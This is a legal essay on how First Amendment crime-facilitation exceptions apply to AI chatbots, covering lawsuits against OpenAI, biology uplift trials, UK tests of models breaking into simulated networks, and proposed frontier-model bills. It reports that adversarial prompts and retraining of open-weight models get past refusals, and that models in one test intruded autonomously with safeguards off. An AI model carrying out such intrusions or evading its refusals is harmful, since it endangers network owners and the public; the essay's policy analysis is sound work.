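Every large AI company knows that some of its customers will misuse its product. Volokh rejected such knowledge as a test for publishers, and the Supreme Court has rejected something similar in tort law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. The group had used platforms open to the general public in the same way as everyone else, and the companies' failure to stop it did not amount to knowingly giving substantial assistance to the attack.

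The decision interpreted a statute, not the First Amendment, but it suggests that an AI company's general awareness would often be too little for liability even before a court reached the Constitution. Plaintiffs can try to distinguish the case because Twitter carried posts that other people had written, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer to each request. In *Garcia*, Conway allowed an aiding and abetting claim against Google partly because Google, unlike the platforms in *Taamneh*, had allegedly tailored its computing services to the chatbot developer's needs. Yet the platforms in *Taamneh* also used algorithms to match content to each user, and the Court treated that as part of a service offered to everyone, so automatic tailoring may not be enough to distinguish a chatbot.

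A developer's general awareness of misuse could matter more when the output has no lawful use. If pornographic images of real people who did not consent are unprotected, Volokh would hold developers liable only when they knew people were using their products to make such images and failed to take reasonable measures that would not unduly interfere with protected material. Unlike blocking every answer about locks or explosives, blocking such images deprives no lawful audience of anything it has a right to see.

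### Knowing about a flagged user

A company comes closer to the burglar's position once its staff have looked at a particular user. *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, is the most detailed example. The facts here are allegations from the *Complaint* (2026) by Edelson PC, the plaintiff's lawyers. Jane Doe's former boyfriend came to believe that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He used ChatGPT to produce dozens of documents that looked like clinical assessments of Doe, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

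According to Doe, OpenAI then received several warnings:

1. On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity after an automated system flagged it. He appealed, and the company upheld the decision the same day.
2. On August 29, after a member of the safety team had reviewed the account, OpenAI told him that the deactivation was a mistake and restored his access.
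3. On November 13, Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and described how he was using ChatGPT against her. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She heard nothing more.

On December 31 he allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message, which he sent to Doe and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial.

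These allegations would show much more than general awareness, but they may still fall short of what Volokh's exception requires. A flag for mass casualty weapons is some evidence that a user is dangerous, but not that the company knew he would use the next answer to stalk someone. The human review could even help OpenAI, because an employee who honestly judged the flag to be a mistake did not know the man was planning a crime.

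Doe's lawyers respond that the account contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But their evidence for those titles is a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, almost a month after the review, and they acknowledge that she has no direct access to his chat logs. Volokh guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* that the second title referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in mothers deprives fetuses of oxygen, not to a plan to hurt anyone. A company that inferred from such titles that a user planned harm would often be wrong.

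Doe's own message is stronger evidence, because it identified the user, the victim and the method. Someone at OpenAI who read it could have known that the man would probably use further reports about her to harass her. The threat he encoded in December is a weaker example of facilitation. Converting text into a standard code takes seconds with free tools, so the help was probably not substantial, even if the threat was a crime.

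Courts have made a similar distinction for banks in aiding and abetting cases. Conway explained in *Garcia* that ignoring red flags on a customer's account does not amount to the actual knowledge the law requires, but a court may infer that knowledge when the bank's own investigators have examined the account and found something wrong. By that standard, Doe's message and OpenAI's response matter more than the automated flag. But most of her claims are for negligence and defective design, which require less than actual knowledge. That makes them easier to prove, but more vulnerable to a First Amendment defense if the chatbot's answers count as speech.

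The Supreme Court recently adopted a rule less favorable to plaintiffs in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies sued an internet provider for continuing to serve subscribers whom they had repeatedly accused of piracy. The Court held that knowledge of this kind did not make the provider liable. The provider had to intend that people use its service to infringe, and plaintiffs could show that intent only if it had encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. If courts applied that rule to chatbots, even a well-founded warning about a particular user would not be enough to make the company liable. But *Cox* was a copyright case, and an internet connection contributes less to a specific wrong than an answer written for the person who commits it.

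Doe also asked the court to cut off the man's access. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his accounts suspended until a hearing on May 6, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. The temporary order does not decide whether the allegations are true. Volokh saw no constitutional problem with OpenAI choosing to suspend the accounts, but saw serious problems with a court requiring it, especially since the man was not a party to the case and could not defend his own rights. OpenAI argued that the order would also stop him from using ChatGPT to look up ordinary information. The known-listener exception would not justify that, since it covers particular speech that helps someone commit a crime, not everything a suspected criminal might read.

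A company that bans a dangerous user can still face blame. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge the following February. Once a company stops answering the user, the remaining complaint is that it failed to warn anyone. Volokh's exception does not address that complaint, because it concerns what a speaker may say.

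### What notice does in libel cases

Volokh has made his own argument about notice in libel cases. Public officials and public figures who sue must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An AI company usually knows nothing about an invented accusation when its chatbot first produces it. But if the victim reports the error and the company takes no reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from repeating it, Volokh thinks the company would know that its software was spreading a falsehood. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, which offers a different and unusual theory of how to prove actual malice.

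Volokh suggests a similar approach to false information that causes physical harm. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for negligent errors about deadly species, but left open whether a publisher could be liable for intentional misrepresentation. Volokh infers that an AI company might be liable if it knew of a specific error and did not try to correct it.

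Notice works differently for accurate information about crime than for libel. A libel victim identifies a false statement that the company can suppress with little harm to anyone else. Someone who reports that a chatbot explains how to pick locks identifies true information with many lawful uses, and the company still does not know which user is a burglar. Notice helps with crime-facilitating speech mainly when it identifies a person, as Doe's did, but the company must then judge what that person intends to do, which a libel notice does not require.

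### A purpose stated in the prompt

The last possibility is that a user reveals his plan to the chatbot and no human reads it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has come close to treating that as knowledge. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Uthmeier later opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over answers ChatGPT allegedly gave Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting. He said prosecutors would charge the chatbot with murder as a principal if it were a person, since Florida treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he also described a criminal case over a language model as "uncharted territory".

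Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and that the company should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

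Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) counters that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal murderous intent. If so, even a human who answered them might not have known enough for the known-listener exception to apply, since many people ask when a student union is busy. The full conversation could change that judgment, particularly if Ikner had said what he meant to do.

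Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its consumer protection law. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit will probably serve as a model for other plaintiffs. A federal judge has since returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

The case is clearer if a user types that he intends to break into his neighbor's house that night and asks how to open the lock. A locksmith who answered would know that he was helping a burglar. A model's answer may also depend on the stated plan, since developers can train it to refuse such requests. But criminal law attributes knowledge to people and companies, and a chatbot is neither. Volokh and colleagues doubted in 2023 that these programs were reasoning or trying to communicate. Even if more capable models do reason, a court would still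 need grounds for treating a model's inferences as its developer's knowledge.

A court could hold that nobody knew how the answer would be used, and the exception would then never apply to a fully automated answer. That would be odd, because a company could lawfully help self-declared burglars as long as its employees did not read their messages. The court could instead treat the model like an employee, whose knowledge the law often attributes to the employer. The exception would then cover answers to the burglars, but the company could also be liable for its answer to every prompt its software misinterpreted, including prompts from novelists, people making jokes and researchers testing its safeguards.

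Volokh's treatment of libel and nonconsensual images suggests a narrower alternative. A court could ask whether the company knew, perhaps from its own tests, that its chatbot gave substantial help to users who announced a criminal plan, and whether it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this. This test goes beyond the known-listener exception as Volokh wrote it, because the company would not need to know about any particular user. But his main reason for the exception would still apply, since refusing to help people who say they are about to commit a crime withholds little from anyone else. The test would not cover answers to users who ask the same question without revealing their plans.

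## May the government restrict AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks?

When users don't reveal their plans, the known-listener exception gives little support for a restriction, so any restriction has to rest on the answer's content, as Volokh's other two exceptions do. The extraordinary-harm exception could cover some answers about biological weapons. The no-lawful-use exception adds little in biology, where nearly every fact has some medical or scientific use, but it covers a few things a hacker might ask for.

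### Which biology answers are dangerous enough?

The threshold for Volokh's exception is tens of thousands of deaths in one incident, so an answer doesn't qualify just because it concerns something poisonous or infectious. If a chatbot helps someone extract a toxin and poison a relative, the exception does not apply, because the crime is an ordinary murder. The clearest case for the exception is workable directions for making a virus that could start a pandemic. Most questions biologists ask a chatbot, such as how a virus enters a cell or why a vaccine stopped working, fall far below the threshold.

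The hard cases are answers that would help at some stage of making a weapon and also help in ordinary research, as the mousepox paper did. A user could also ask for a whole project in pieces, each of which looks like coursework. Volokh had books and articles in mind, and a court can read a whole book and decide how much it helps. With a chatbot, the court would first have to decide whether to judge the single answer or the whole conversation. The conversation seems the better unit, because the help becomes substantial only when the pieces are combined, and a law that banned each piece separately would ban much of a microbiology course.

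AI companies have found it hard to block dangerous biology without also blocking harmless work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but it still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic may refuse what it likes because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. But a statute requiring the original blocks would have stopped a lot of harmless science. Even the narrower blocks probably go beyond Volokh's exception, because most virology has nothing to do with killing tens of thousands of people.

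### Does AI help enough to matter?

Even for weapons like these, Volokh's test requires that the speech give substantial help. Researchers measure something similar when they study uplift, the ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond what other sources provide.

The newest controlled study appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November with Beam, its first open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Twenty participants worked on a planning task, with no laboratory work, using either Beam or a rival model called Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. A trial with twenty people would miss anything but a large effect. Because the comparison group also had a capable AI model, the study tests only whether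 Beam helped more than a model people could already use, not how much AI adds to an internet search.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that did compare AI with the internet alone. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

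The AI group did get further. More of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from a modest loss to a 2.6-fold gain. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did the tasks separately, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, so the trial cannot show whether anyone could carry out a whole project. A coauthor, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), described the result as a snapshot of mid-2025.

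*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamines the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the trial's tasks. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having chosen the right materials. The new paper found that only 29 of them went on to use a design that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded. Many participants therefore failed before their lab skills could matter, partly because the models gave them bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody has repeated the trial with these newer models, so we can only guess how much better novices would do now, but the old result is weak evidence that current models give little help.

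*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI already had a large effect on work done entirely at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets with expert scores. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can recognize wrong answers.

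This last point matters for the legal test because the government fears the few people who would attempt an attack, not the average undergraduate, and some of those people may already have laboratory experience. Anthropic has blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A court could accept that AI barely helps a typical beginner and still find that it substantially helps someone with laboratory experience. But Volokh's requirement applies to particular speech, and proof that a model is good at biology would not show that a given answer brings anyone much closer to a weapon. The government would have the strongest case for restricting complete directions fitted to a user's circumstances, and a weak case for restricting general explanations.

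### What "already available" means now

An AI company might defend an answer by pointing out that every fact in it is already public. The defense works well for a copied manual, since a criminal can find another copy, and Volokh thinks a ban may fail if it cannot make a work less available.

The defense that the facts are already public is weaker for a chatbot. Zhang's comparison group could use the whole internet and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, but still did far worse than the group with AI help. Most of the work is finding the right facts, seeing how they fit together and adapting them to the materials at hand, and a model can do that for the user. It can also explain why the last attempt failed. A court that asked only whether the facts were public would overlook this help.

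Still, courts should be careful with this argument. Textbooks and review articles also collect scattered facts and make them usable, so they could lose protection too if assembling public information were enough to remove it. The argument is safest when courts use it only to judge whether help is substantial, once they have found that the speech concerns a mass-casualty weapon.

The comparison should also include other AI systems. If anyone can get the same directions from a model on their own computer, forbidding one company to give them will prevent few attacks. Using a rival model as the baseline, as Reflection does, therefore makes some legal sense, but each release then makes the next one look less harmful.

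### Why most security information stays protected

The answer is different for software flaws. The people who run a system need to know how attackers get in, often in as much detail as the attackers do. Breaking into computers usually leads to theft or disruption, which is far less serious than mass death.

Volokh recognized that such break-ins are felonies and that together they can cost billions of dollars. He would still protect the information because he feared that banning it would lead to bans on less harmful speech. His exception for extraordinary harm counts deaths in a single incident, so many separate thefts would not qualify, even when taken together.

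AI challenges this reasoning by making skilled attacks easier to carry out. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The designers had not planted a way in, and the network's design had gone through a security review (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only that April.

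The conditions favored the attacker because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The result shows what the model can do under these conditions, but not that a customer could get the public version to do the same to a company that is monitoring its network.

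For Volokh's test, the result changes the amount of likely harm more than the kind. Many more people may soon be able to break into a company's network and steal its data or shut it down, which is a strong reason to improve defenses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). They will struggle to do that if models aren't allowed to explain how the attacks work. A fair objection is that cheap, repeated attacks might eventually do more damage than a single disaster. But if courts began adding up the harm from ordinary crimes, the same reasoning would justify banning information about guns and drugs.

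The government could still restrict some answers. A working password for somebody else's account has virtually no lawful use to a stranger, so the no-lawful-use exception would cover a chatbot that revealed one. Details of a flaw in one hospital's network are a harder case, because the hospital's staff and the testers it hires can use them lawfully, but almost nobody else can. A law could allow disclosure to them and forbid it to everyone else. A flaw in software that thousands of hospitals run, however, is ordinary security information.

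The extraordinary-harm exception could also apply to a cyberattack if it threatened deaths on the scale of a biological attack, perhaps by causing a disaster at an industrial plant. The government would have to show that the particular answer substantially helped with such an attack, not just that attacks on infrastructure are sometimes dangerous.

### Code that runs and agents that act

Much of what a model gives a hacker is computer code, and Volokh took no position on whether restricting source code targets what the code communicates or only what it does when it runs. Either way, his analysis covers an English description of the method the code carries out.

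The courts had not settled the matter. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but the full court agreed to rehear the case and the appeal ended before it ruled. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. Under that approach, the government could restrict a finished attack program more easily than an explanation of the flaw it exploits, though this distinction is harder to maintain when an AI model can turn the explanation into the program in minutes.

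An AI agent that carries out an attack is an easier case. When the Astra models broke into Zero Energy, they sent commands to machines, and nobody had to learn anything for the attack to succeed. It is as if the retired burglar had opened the safe himself. An unauthorized break-in doesn't inform anyone, so it has none of the lawful uses that lead Volokh to protect dual-use speech. A law against such break-ins does not become a speech law just because the AI agent uses language to carry them out.

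OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability covers both sides of this line. A model can qualify by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by devising and executing a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. The second ability includes action, while the first may produce only code, which a defender might also use to prove that a flaw is real. A legislature could forbid AI agents from entering systems without permission but still let them test a consenting owner's network and report what they find.

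### Control at one point, and copies beyond control

Volokh doubted bans on published instructions because mirror sites could keep the instructions available. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers and has no mirror sites, so the developer can change its answers for every user at once. The developer can also treat users differently. OpenAI, for example, refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

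This control is imperfect. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests in tests that tried to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Zhang's biology study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Still, restricting hosted models would probably prevent more harm than banning *Hit Man* could have in 2005, which removes part of Volokh's practical case against restriction.

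Open-weight models make restrictions harder to enforce. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot see how they use it, suspend a dangerous user or take the copies back. Users can also retrain a model to stop refusing. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure applies only to the model as released, not to altered copies. A US law also would not reach downloads from foreign developers. Strict rules for hosted models might then mostly inconvenience lawful users, while determined attackers switched to a model on their own machines. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. Even a lag of a few months gives defenders time to act.

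### Damages, required refusals and approval before release

A legislature that wants to restrict the few answers Volokh's exceptions cover could let victims sue after an attack, order companies to refuse certain requests, or require companies to get government permission before releasing a model.

Damages raise no prior restraint problem, because they do not stop speech beforehand. But Volokh's test applies to lawsuits too, so victims could not recover for a protected answer. An AI company can bear liability somewhat better than an author can, since it charges for its answers and can spread the cost among its customers. Still, it collects only part of what a good answer is worth to medicine or security, and heavy liability would make it refuse too much. The threat of damages would deter it too little from contributing to a pandemic, because no company could pay for tens of thousands of deaths.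 Lawsuits are therefore least useful for the harms that the extraordinary-harm exception was meant to cover.

A duty to refuse dangerous requests applies before any harm occurs. Volokh's test would allow such a duty for directions to make a pandemic virus but forbid it for information about software flaws in general. If a company faces punishment only after a court finds that it gave a forbidden answer, the law works like an ordinary criminal statute. If officials send companies a list of topics to block, the law comes closer to the compulsory filtering that Volokh thought might be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Under either approach, some harmless requests would be refused. By Reflection's own measure, Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests, and a company that feared penalties would accept more such errors. The statute would need to define narrowly what must be refused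 and allow some tolerance for honest mistakes, both in refusing harmless requests and in answering forbidden ones.

Three proposals in Congress go further. Each would set up evaluations of frontier models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. None was law as of December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

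The liability provision raises the least difficulty, at least where the "actions" it covers are things like break-ins rather than answers. Evaluations alone do not block any models. The MONITOR Act has the most serious problem, because requiring everyone to get permission before publishing is the oldest form of prior restraint. The other two proposals raise the same problem whenever the government uses its power under them to block a model.

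A court's ruling may depend on why the regulator blocks a model. If the regulator finds that the model attacks computer networks on its own, it is regulating a dangerous machine, much like grounding an unsafe aircraft. If it objects to what the model would tell people about viruses, it is licensing speech, and blocking the whole model also stops every lawful answer. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that shut a newspaper over its past articles, but suggested that the government could stop a paper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. By that reasoning, a court would more readily let the regulator require safeguards against a few catastrophic answers than let it keep the model off the market.

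The procedure for restricting a model would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court allowed a state to license films only if the censor had to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. A law that let a regulator hold back a model for months under a vague standard would probably fail that test.

The conflict is sharpest for open-weight models. Damages come too late once a model is released, and users can remove its refusals, so the government's only chance to act may be before release. The extraordinary-harm exception gives it a serious argument for acting then, but it would need evidence that the new model adds substantially to what people can already download. Reflection tried to measure this in a trial, but twenty participants are too few for a court to rely on.
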